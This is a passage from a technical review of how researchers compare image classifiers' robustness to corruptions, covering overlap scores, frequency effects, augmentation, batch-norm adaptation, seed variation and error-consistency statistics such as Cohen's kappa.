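$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is the robustness gained on $c_2$ by training on $c_1$, divided by the robustness gained on $c_2$ by training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$. In an invented example, $c_1$ is noise, $c_2$ is blur, and the standard network has robustness scores of 0.50 on noise and 0.60 on blur. Training on noise raises these to 0.90 and 0.75, and training on blur raises them to 0.60 and 0.90. Noise training therefore achieves half of blur training's gain on blur (0.15 out of 0.30), and blur training achieves a quarter of noise training's gain on noise (0.10 out of 0.40). The overlapping score is the average of the two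 fractions, 0.375. The score would be 1 for identical corruptions and 0 for corruptions with no transfer between them.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, who devised the score, computed it for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The three noises overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped, but less. Laugros et al. got very similar results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and took this as a sign that overlap doesn't depend on the architecture. That is plausible, but two networks are a small sample, and both are convolutional with shortcut connections. The results may also be similar because the two architectures learn similar defences, which the scores can't rule out.

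Overlap makes different training methods look alike. The next table gives average corruption errors, relative to AlexNet, for a standard ResNet-50 and four robust models. One robust model was trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. The other three use AugMix, which blends several simple transformations of each training image; ANT, which adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful; and DeepAugment, which distorts images using a neural network's internal features.

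| Corruption error (%) | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more on the eight overlapping types in the first column than on the other seven. "Border" replaces the edge of the image with a uniform band, and "obstruction" covers part of the image with a uniform square. Neither overlaps with any ImageNet-C corruption, and three of the four robust models did worse on them than the standard network. Testing on ImageNet-C alone would therefore have been misleading about what the methods have in common.

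A benchmark can contain fewer independent tests than corruptions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped forty corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. Five of the categories have a clear theme: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. Across 21 existing models, the accuracy losses caused by two corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average when the corruptions were in the same category and at 0.10 when they were in different categories.

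A standard formula uses such correlations to roughly estimate the equivalent number of independent tests. Averaging $n$ measurements with a mean correlation of $\bar r$ is as precise as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)\bar r)$ independent ones. If ImageNet-C's four official groups behaved like these categories, $\bar r$ would be about 0.21 and its fifteen corruptions would be equivalent to about four independent tests. The official groups don't match the six categories, so this estimate could easily be off by one or two.

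### Noise training, adversarial training and image frequencies

One explanation for the overlap between noise and blur is that both tend to affect high spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and the high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so in relative terms the noise mostly disturbs fine detail. Many blurs remove fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

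Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to explain why some training methods help on certain corruptions and hurt on others. They trained one architecture in several ways and tested the resulting networks on CIFAR-10-C. One network trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and another on images with adversarial perturbations (adversarial training). A third had a fixed low-pass filter that removed high frequencies from each image before the first layer.

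| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

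Noise training and adversarial training both improved performance on every noise type, glass blur, Gaussian blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Both hurt performance on fog, contrast and brightness, and neither made much difference on defocus blur. Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation more directly by adding noise at one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

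These results are a good test of whether similar profiles imply similar computation. Across all fifteen corruptions, the changes in accuracy relative to ordinary training correlate at 0.88 between noise training and adversarial training, and at 0.80 between adversarial training and the low-pass filter. Shared difficulty can't explain these correlations, because the ordinary network's profile is already subtracted. In a large pool of ordinarily trained networks, the adjusted profiles of these models would correlate about as highly.

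The filtered network and the adversarially trained one share a computation in a loose sense, since both rely more on coarse information than an ordinary network does. But a fixed operation discards the fine detail before the filtered network's first layer, while the adversarially trained network's learned weights must make its answer insensitive to that detail. The matching changes suggest a common preference for coarse information but don't show how each network implements it.

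The frequency account also fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog, which should have made it more robust to fog. Instead, its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and at the highest severity it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the network became more robust to low-frequency noise. They suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because coarse structure contains so much of the information in photographs. Frequency content therefore predicts the effects of training better for noise and blur than for fog.

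### Training images that resemble the test

Benchmark rules usually forbid training on the test corruptions themselves. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that networks can still benefit from training on augmentations that resemble those corruptions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images overlaid with altered copies of themselves, then tested the networks on motion blur. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur. Training with shifted, sheared or rotated copies lowered the error considerably, while changing the copies' colours did not help.

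To measure the resemblance, they used a reference network that had seen only standard training images. Let $f(t)$ be the average change that a transformation $t$ causes in this network's last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ (a recipe for altering training images) and a corruption $p_c$ is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

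where $A$ is a large random sample of the scheme's transformations. The formula takes the closest transformation in the sample because a few similar training images are enough. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training data, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

They computed this distance for 512 schemes, made from all combinations of nine simple transformations, and trained a network with each. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, though not on brightness, so networks trained with schemes that more closely resembled a corruption usually made fewer errors on it.

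If resemblance causes the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble the training images. Mintun and colleagues built thirty new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a standard ResNet-50 did about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C. All seven augmentation methods they tested had higher errors on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The table shows three of these methods. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

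| Error (%) | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 7.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform practically the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage over standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half. The new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder, because five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as a larger training set or a different architecture, show no consistent increase in error on them.

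More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) cites the result as a warning that augmentation can overfit to specific types of corruption. The reshuffled rankings on LAION-C, also from 2025, are stronger evidence because they come from new distortions and much newer models.

Repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork changes its textures but keeps the outlines, so a network trained on these stylised images has to rely more on shape. These networks are also more robust to corruptions, and many researchers had attributed this to their reliance on shape. If they were right, a similar gain in robustness would suggest a similar use of shape.

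Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings that keep outlines and remove texture. All their ResNet-18s reached about 87% accuracy on clean images from 20 ImageNet classes. To measure shape bias, they used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how many out of 100 each network classified by shape.

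| Training images | Classified by shape (of 100) | Classified by texture (of 100) | Mean accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

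Every network except the first also trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. Across these six networks, the correlation between the number of shape decisions and accuracy under corruption is −0.04, and the most robust network made the second-fewest shape decisions. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that training on varied styles close to real photographs makes networks robust, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

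The networks trained on photographs and on edge maps have similar profiles. Their accuracies correlate at 0.91 across speckle noise, Gaussian blur, frost and pixelation, the four corruptions for which the study lists results for both networks. However, on a larger set of 400 pictures with conflicting cues, the edge-map network classified 193 by shape, and the photograph network only 63. The correlation is based on only four corruptions and isn't adjusted for some corruptions being harder for networks in general. Still, two networks can largely agree on which corruptions are hard while relying on quite different cues.

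### What a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much these other causes weaken the evidence. Suppose two models that share an internal computation have matching profiles with probability 0.95. Two models that don't share one also match with probability 0.80, because they face the same hard corruptions, are about equally accurate and trained on similar images. The numbers are invented. For somebody who starts out undecided, a match leads to

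$$P(\text{shared}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.80\times0.5}\approx0.54.$$

A match that looks like strong confirmation has raised the probability by just four points, because only the ratio of the two probabilities counts, and 0.95/0.80 is 1.19.

Matches on many corruptions are stronger evidence than a match on one, but how much stronger depends on how many independent tests the corruptions provide. Suppose the same two probabilities apply to each corruption separately. If fifteen corruptions were fifteen independent tests, a match on all of them would multiply the odds by $1.19^{15}$, or about 13, and the probability would rise to 0.93. With only four independent tests, it would rise to 0.67. Counting fifteen matches as fifteen independent pieces of evidence therefore leads to far too much confidence.

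It is more effective to make matches rarer among models that do not share a computation. Suppose a comparison of adjusted profiles gives a match for 60% of pairs that share a computation and 20% of pairs that do not. Matches are now less likely for both kinds of pair, but a match triples the odds that the two models share a computation, raising a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.75.

### An analogy from damaged language models

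In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, Wang and Bagci (2026) measured how much one such common cause contributes to a shared pattern of failure. The study is only an analogy, because it concerns damage to a network's weights, not image corruptions. Wang and Bagci damaged eight language models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and three were compression methods for making models smaller. At each level of damage, the models answered questions from sixteen tasks, including arithmetic, naming capital cities and copying a nonsense word.

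For each model and type of damage, Wang and Bagci fitted the curve

$$c_m(d)\approx\exp(-n_m h(d)),$$

where $c_m(d)$ is the share of the original score, corrected for guessing, that remains at dose $d$. The damage determines $h(d)$, which is the same for all tasks, and $n_m$ is the fragility of a particular task in a particular answer format. They then separated the effect of the task from that of the format and compared the task effects between models. Under the same random damage, the median correlation between two models was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the damage. The tasks failed in nearly the same order in all the models.

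Much of this agreement comes from differences in answer margin between tasks. A task's answer margin is the average gap, in log-probability, between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one in the undamaged model. When the margin is small, a small disturbance can put a wrong answer ahead. When Wang and Bagci averaged the task effects over the types of damage, the median correlation between models was 0.946. It fell to 0.678 after they removed the part of the effects that the margin predicts within each model, but only to 0.921 when they instead removed the part that the model's original accuracy predicts.

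The order of failure therefore depends partly on how securely the models perform each task, which accuracy measures poorly. The margin does not explain the remaining 0.678, though some of this may still be due to the margin if the average gap is an imperfect measure of how secure a task is. Properties of the tasks could also contribute, since arithmetic became more fragile with each additional number to be summed. Similar training text or a similar internal organisation could also play a part. The study compared answers and did not trace internal steps, so it can't determine how much each factor contributes to the rest.

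The agreement also has limits. Under GPTQ, a method that stores weights with fewer bits, the median correlation between models was only 0.095, although it came from six pairs. On longer tasks such as writing code, 10 of 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept their place in the order, below the 75% criterion that Wang and Bagci had set in advance.

Image classifiers also have margins, the gap between the score for the correct category and the highest score for any other category. If the same mechanism applies, a corruption will first change the answers with narrow margins, whatever computation produced them. Comparing only classifiers with equal clean accuracy, the usual precaution, may then fail to control for most of this common cause.

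### Same weights, different robustness

A network's robustness can change a lot while all its learned weights stay fixed, so low agreement between two networks' profiles does not necessarily mean that the networks work differently.

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps the activations within a layer in a standard range. In its basic form, it replaces an activation $z$ with

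$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature's activations. After training, the network keeps using the values from its training images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and fog raises the mean to 3. A perfectly typical activation of 3 in a foggy image then becomes $+1$ after normalisation, and later layers treat the feature as unusually strong.

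Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the corrupted images, separately for each corruption and severity, without using labels or changing the weights. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell by 14.5 points, from 76.7% to 62.2%, whereas ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were only 3.3 points apart. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The error fell for all 25 architectures they tested, often by about ten points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, separately confirmed the effect and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

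Adapting the statistics can also reverse which of two networks has the lower error. Before adaptation, a ResNet-50 trained with ANT had a lower mean corruption error than one trained with AugMix (63.4% against 65.3%). After adaptation, the AugMix network had the lower error (51.0% against 53.6%).

Schneider and colleagues infer that the features a network relies on are still present in the corrupted images, but on the wrong scale. A control experiment supports this, because adaptation no longer helped when they mixed all corruptions and severities, which left no common shift to correct.

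An adapted network performs the same steps as the original if we ignore the scale of activations when describing them. Each filter still detects the same pattern and passes its result to the same place. But the network's input-output function and some of its internal values are different, and a corruption test would give very different results for the two versions.

Mummadi and colleagues kept the convolutional filters fixed and retrained the scale and shift that a normalisation layer applies to $\hat z$, using labelled images with the corruption in question. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise. They conclude that ordinary training already produces robust features but gives them little weight. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Schneider and colleagues cite work in which training scales and shifts alone was effective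 even in networks with random filters, so some of the gain may come from new combinations of features rather than from robust features that already existed.

These results apply mainly to older networks. When Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, its error fell from 66.6% to 56.7%. The error of the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images only fell from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got slightly worse. Most vision transformers normalise each input by its own statistics, so they have no stored statistics that can go out of date.

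### Same recipe, different seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on clean images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the 50 models. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for brightness, 0.7 for motion blur, 0.8 for contrast and 2.4 for pixelation. With 50,000 test images, sampling error would account for only about 0.2 points on pixelation, so nearly all of that variation comes from training.

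If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the difference on pixelation between two ResNet-50 runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and one pair in twenty will differ by more than 6.6 points. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 differ mostly on pixelation, where the gap is 22% of AlexNet's error rate, or well over ten percentage points. That is probably too large for the seed alone to explain, if these two architectures vary about as much as ResNet-50 does.

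Small differences between profiles, however, can come from the random seed alone. Runs that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another or on clean images, and every confidence interval for these correlations included zero. With fifty runs, the intervals are fairly wide, so weak correlations are possible. But seeds evidently change individual entries of the profile as well as overall performance, and adjusted profiles are sensitive to such changes. Extensive pre-training did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of BiT that started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the final stage of training had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on contrast.

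This variation has two possible explanations. All fifty networks may follow the same steps with slightly different thresholds, in which case profiles can differ without any interesting difference in computation. Or the seeds may lead to networks that rely on different features. D'Amour and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They compared two models for diagnosing eye disease, identical except for the seed of the last training stage, and found that their confidence scores were similarly reliable on familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on a new camera. They suggest that such models "process images in systematically different ways". But this evidence is also behavioural, and a shifted threshold might produce the same result.

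*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation as a source of error to a statistical model of false claims in medical imaging. Its simulations show that researchers need stronger evidence to declare one model better than another when they account for this variation, and the same caution applies to declaring two models different.

### Similar noises, little transfer

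Networks that differ only in their training data can also have different robustness profiles. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion, using 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. Each network did better than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was at chance level on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. Training on uniform noise did not make a network robust to salt-and-pepper noise either, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

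The result is hard to reconcile with the strong overlap between noises in ImageNet-C, or with Yin and colleagues' network, whose accuracy on impulse noise rose by 29 points after training on Gaussian noise. The studies differed in image size, noise strength, number of categories, and how they mixed clean and noisy training images. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters. Robustness to one noise thus often transfers to another, but not always, and how similar two noises look to a person is a poor predictor of whether it will.

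A single choice about training images can give two copies of one architecture opposite strengths on two types of noise. Each copy must have learned something that suits its own noise, so their computations presumably differ somewhere. But we cannot tell from the mismatched profiles whether the difference is confined to an early filtering stage or runs through the whole network.

With the probabilities used earlier, a mismatch would lower an even prior that two networks share a computation to 0.20, because only 5% of pairs that share a computation fail to match, compared with 20% of other pairs. A match would raise it only to 0.54. But the effect of a mismatch depends on the assumption that a shared computation almost guarantees a match. If seeds, normalisation statistics and training images cause mismatches in 30% of pairs that share a computation and 40% of those that don't, the probability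 falls only to 0.43. Training each architecture several times would give an estimate of the 30%, but only if we assume that runs with different seeds share a computation.

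## Whether two models fail on the same corrupted images

Two networks can have the same error rate without missing the same images. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 each misclassify fewer than a third of clean photographs, so they could have no errors in common. Comparing them image by image is a harder test than comparing their profiles, because they have to agree on thousands of images. But networks can pass this test for the same reason their profiles match, which is that some images are hard for almost any classifier.

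### Error consistency

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed in *Beyond accuracy*. For each image, one records only whether each classifier was right or wrong. Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. If the classifiers have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and err independently, the expected share is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

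Error consistency is Cohen's kappa computed from these two shares:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This table again uses two classifiers that each label 60 of 100 foggy photographs correctly, so $p_{\text{exp}} = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$. In every row, both classifiers' profiles have a 40% error rate for fog.

| Errors of the two classifiers | Both right | Both wrong | $p_{\text{obs}}$ | $\kappa$ |
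|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.67 |
| Independent | 36 | 16 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Partly shared | 48 | 28 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Identical | 60 | 40 | 1.00 | 1 |

Correcting for chance matters most when the classifiers are accurate. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of images, so uncorrected agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

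### What kappa means when accuracies match, and when they don't

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a concrete interpretation. Suppose the second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$. Otherwise it is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy as the first. The two agree on every copied result and on a share $p_{\text{exp}}$ of the rest:

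$$p_{\text{obs}} = p_{\text{copy}} + (1-p_{\text{copy}})\,p_{\text{exp}}.$$

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives $\kappa = p_{\text{copy}}$. The partly shared errors in the table are what one would expect if the second classifier copied half of its results. No network copies another, so copying stands in for whatever makes the results coincide. The model doesn't cover negative values of kappa.

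If the accuracies differ, kappa also depends on the size of the difference. For a classifier $B$ that copies from $A$, Klein and colleagues derive a formula that for right-or-wrong results comes to

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{2\,p_A(1-p_A)}{p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A)}.$$

The formula depends on which classifier is copied. Suppose one classifier is right on 60% of images and the other on 90%, and the second is right wherever the first is. Kappa is then 0.29, which corresponds to copying 25% of results if the less accurate classifier is copied, and 67% if the more accurate one is. Kappa also equals the copying probability when the copied classifier is right on exactly half of the images, because the fraction is then 1.

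In that example, 0.29 is also the highest kappa the two classifiers can reach. In general,

$$\kappa_{\max} = 1 - \frac{|p_A-p_B|}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This bound can be low in real comparisons. Under motion blur at the highest severity, ResNet-50 is right on 10.0% of images and BiT, the larger network mentioned earlier, on 51.5%. Their kappa cannot exceed 0.19, even if BiT recognises every image that ResNet-50 does. Kappa also has a lower bound, which is −0.67 for two classifiers at 60% accuracy but only −0.11 for two at 90%, because classifiers that make so few errors agree on most images even if they never fail on the same one. Kappa can take the full range from −1 to 1 only if both classifiers are right exactly half the time. If only one classifier makes errors, kappa is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined.

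VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are close enough in accuracy on clean photographs that their error rates are compatible with any kappa from −0.41 to 0.94. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these rates about whether the two networks miss the same images.

### How many images a comparison needs

Kappa is noisy on small test sets. Klein and colleagues estimate this noise with a bootstrap. They resample the images at random, as described earlier for profiles, and take the middle 95% of the recomputed kappas as a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 images, and wider for classifiers close to 0% or 100% accuracy. A measured value of 0.5 could easily come from a true value of 0.4 or 0.6. They recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

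Two networks can classify all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so it would then be about 0.02. Small samples are mainly a problem for comparisons with people, who can't classify 50,000 photographs in a laboratory.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* provides the standard dataset for such comparisons, called model-vs-human. It contains the answers of 52 networks, and usually four to six people, on photographs under 17 manipulations. Many of these are corruptions, such as uniform noise or reduced contrast, but the set also includes sketches and stylised images. Networks and people choose among the same 16 categories, and each condition (usually one manipulation at one strength) has between 160 and 640 images. The benchmark computes a network's kappa with each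 person in each condition, then averages over people, then conditions, then manipulations.

Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation on 10,000 bootstrap samples. The original study's main conclusion, that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people, still held. Many differences between individual networks did not, and every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable. Kendall's coefficient between the original order and the resampled ones averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order. A network near the top therefore probably does agree with people more than one near the bottom, but a gap of two or three places is not evidence of a real difference. The uncertainty can be much larger within a single manipulation.

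They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and uses these human data for part of its score. The networks' answers to individual images were not available, so they simulated those answers with the copy model. Any of the ten highest-ranked networks could have been the second-best.

The remaining conclusion also needs some care, because people's accuracies are closer to one another's than to the networks'. In many conditions, a network and a person differ so much in accuracy that their kappa could not have been high. The lower kappa between people and networks is therefore partly due to the difference in accuracy, which the profiles already show.

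### Whether they give the same wrong label

Error consistency doesn't take into account which wrong labels the classifiers give. Misclassification agreement does. It uses only the images that both classifiers got wrong and applies Cohen's kappa to the wrong labels:

$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde p_o - \tilde p_e}{1-\tilde p_e}, \qquad \tilde p_e = \sum_i q_i^A\, q_i^B.$$

Here $\tilde p_o$ is the share of these images on which the two labels match, and $q_i^A$ is the share that classifier $A$ assigns to category $i$.

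Two classifiers with perfect error consistency can still give different wrong labels to the same images. Suppose the two classifiers that fail on the same fog images, and so have a kappa of 1, each spread their 40 wrong answers evenly over the same four labels. By chance, they would give the same wrong label on a quarter of those images, or ten. If they match on exactly ten, misclassification agreement is 0. If they match on 25, it is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5.

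In real data, too, one measure can be high while the other is low. Using model-vs-human, Xu and colleagues found that people agreed very closely on which low-contrast images they could recognise, but rather little on what they mistook the others for. Under one of the "eidolon" distortions, which scramble an image locally, error consistency was comparatively low and misclassification agreement exceptionally high, both between people and between people and networks. Xu and colleagues suggest that some distortions hide the object and also create something that looks like a particular wrong category.

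When two models give the same wrong label, that is more specific evidence of shared computation than when both are merely wrong, because an image can be mislabeled in many ways. But something in the image itself can suggest a particular wrong label, and networks with quite different internal steps could both choose it. Agreement on wrong labels is also an unreliable measure when the models make few errors on the same images, as with accurate classifiers on mildly corrupted images.

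### Agreement that comes from the images

Kappa's chance level assumes that each classifier is equally likely to fail on every image, but in practice some images are always harder than others. Suppose two networks have nothing in common except that both correctly classify 90% of photographs in light fog and 30% in heavy fog, with independent errors within each severity. If we pool equal numbers of light-fog and heavy-fog images, each network's accuracy is 60%, so the expected agreement is again 52%. The networks actually agree on 82% of the light-fog images and 58% of the heavy-fog ones, or 70% overall, which gives a kappa of 0.375. Kappa is above zero here only because the two severities were pooled.

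Computing kappa separately for each corruption and severity, as the model-vs-human benchmark does, removes this effect, but photographs at the same severity still differ in how hard they are to classify. In fog, practically any classifier recognises a bus that fills the frame more easily than one in the distance.

How much agreement can this produce? Athreya and Malladi show that kappa is a rescaled covariance, in their case between a model's results and the share of people who got each image right. The same algebra applies to two networks. Let $d_i$ be the probability that a network gets image $i$ right, for example across training runs with different seeds. If two networks have the same $d_i$ for every image, an average accuracy of $p$, and otherwise independent results, then

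$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The more the images vary in difficulty, the higher kappa is, even though nothing else links the networks. In the fog example, the variance is 0.09 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, so kappa is again $0.09/0.24 = 0.375$.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, measured how unevenly difficulty is distributed in ImageNet's validation set. Their images were clean, but the same reasoning applies to corrupted ones. They trained variants of a ResNet-18, most of which differed from it in only one respect, such as the optimiser, the learning rate, the initial weights or the order of the training images. One variant used a DenseNet-121 instead. Accuracies stayed between about 66% and 71%, and each variant's kappa with the original network was around 0.7. Changing the architecture lowered agreement no more than slightly unpredictable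 rounding on the graphics cards did.

Across thirteen of these networks, 48.2% of the images were "trivial" (every network got them right) and 14.3% were "impossible" (every network got them wrong). If the images had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, all thirteen would have been right on under 1% of images and all wrong on almost none.

These shares are enough to explain most of the agreement. Suppose two networks are both right on the trivial images, both wrong on the impossible ones, and independent on the remaining 37.5%. At the study's average accuracy of 69%, their kappa would be about 0.57. Anything else the networks share would account for only the difference between 0.57 and roughly 0.7.

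Results were similar for much more varied models. Meding and colleagues compared eleven, including a vision transformer, a network with recurrent connections, an adversarially trained network, one trained on stylised images, and CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. When one model per image was allowed to differ from the rest, 46.0% of images were trivial and 11.5% impossible, so only 42.5% could separate the models.

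They then removed the trivial and impossible images and computed kappa on the rest. Kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that uneven difficulty had been hiding real differences between the models. That is probably right, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because they chose the images using the same models they compared. With only two models, discarding every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. With eleven or thirteen models, the bias is smaller but still lowers kappa. Selecting the images with one group of models and comparing a different group would avoid this bias.

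Several further results suggest that difficulty is a property of the images. Nine people were shown pairs of one trivial and one impossible image, and they correctly picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time. Images with several kinds of object, no clear main subject or an odd presentation tended to be harder. Wrong labels accounted for only a small share of the impossible images. Meding and colleagues also built a dataset of pure noise, with 100 classes that differed only in noise strength, so that neighbouring classes became harder and harder to tell apart. Networks trained on it agreed with each other about as closely as those trained on photographs, although it contained no objects to recognise.

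They also compared the networks' activations. For each network, they measured how much the activations differed between pairs of images, then correlated these differences across networks. The pattern was the same as for the errors. However, this control used only the last fully connected layer, which in a ResNet-18 outputs the category scores. It shows that the networks' scores were similar, as well as their final answers, but it doesn't compare earlier layers.

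For images that differ from the training data, Meding and colleagues quote kappas between convolutional networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on three datasets from *Beyond accuracy*. These values are high, not far below those for clean photographs. But as they point out, such datasets may also contain many images that are trivial or impossible for every network, so high agreement on unusual images doesn't show that the networks process them in the same way.

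### Networks and people on corrupted images

More recent studies mostly compare networks with people, and their results can't replace comparisons between networks. Suppose two networks and a person are each right on 60% of images, and each network has a kappa of 0.4 with the person. The two networks could share the same errors with the person or largely different ones, so their kappa with each other could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.

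On LAION-C, the set of six artificial distortions, Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best networks match or exceed the best human observer in accuracy, but their error consistency with people is modest, at 0.15 to 0.45 in the study's figure and 0 to 0.4 in its main text. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed with strategies that people don't use, such as relying on bits of background between the stickers that cover an object.

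This may be true, but the kappas only weakly support it. Each image had only one human answer, so we don't know how closely people would have agreed. Differences in accuracy also limit kappa. On the luminance checkerboard, with all intensities pooled, the network EVA-G is right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so their kappa could not exceed 0.06, whatever strategies they used.

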